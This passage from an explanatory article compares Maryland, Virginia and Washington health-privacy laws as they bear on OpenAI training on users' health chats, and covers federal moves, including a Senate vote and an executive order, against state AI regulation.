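Maryland's general privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, may restrict OpenAI more than Washington's does. The law, which EPIC cites as a model for protecting health data, lets companies collect and process sensitive data only when "strictly necessary" for a product or service the consumer requested, even if the consumer consents to more. Read literally, it would bar OpenAI from training on Maryland users' identifiable health chats. That would protect people who click "agree" without reading, but it would also prevent willing patients, such as those with rare diseases, from contributing their chats.

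Virginia's law is narrower. Since July 2025, it has barred companies from obtaining, disclosing or selling reproductive or sexual health information without consent, and it lets consumers sue. Information about a pregnancy would therefore get more protection there than a cholesterol result. Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge* describes laws that some states have passed on data from the nervous system. These could matter to Health if users start connecting devices that record brain activity.

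### Could Washington, D.C. override the states?

HIPAA generally lets stricter state privacy laws stand, so it is unlikely to override these rules. They face more recent pressure from efforts to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

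The order doesn't itself cancel any state law. Washington's Act would also be an odd target, because it applies to period trackers and chatbots on the same terms and doesn't single out AI. California's bill on health-care chatbots would be easier to describe as AI regulation. Congress could override both kinds of law with a national privacy statute, but it doesn't appear to have passed one by early December 2026. If Congress passed one, the man in Tacoma might lose his right to sue, while the user in the third state might gain a right to deletion.
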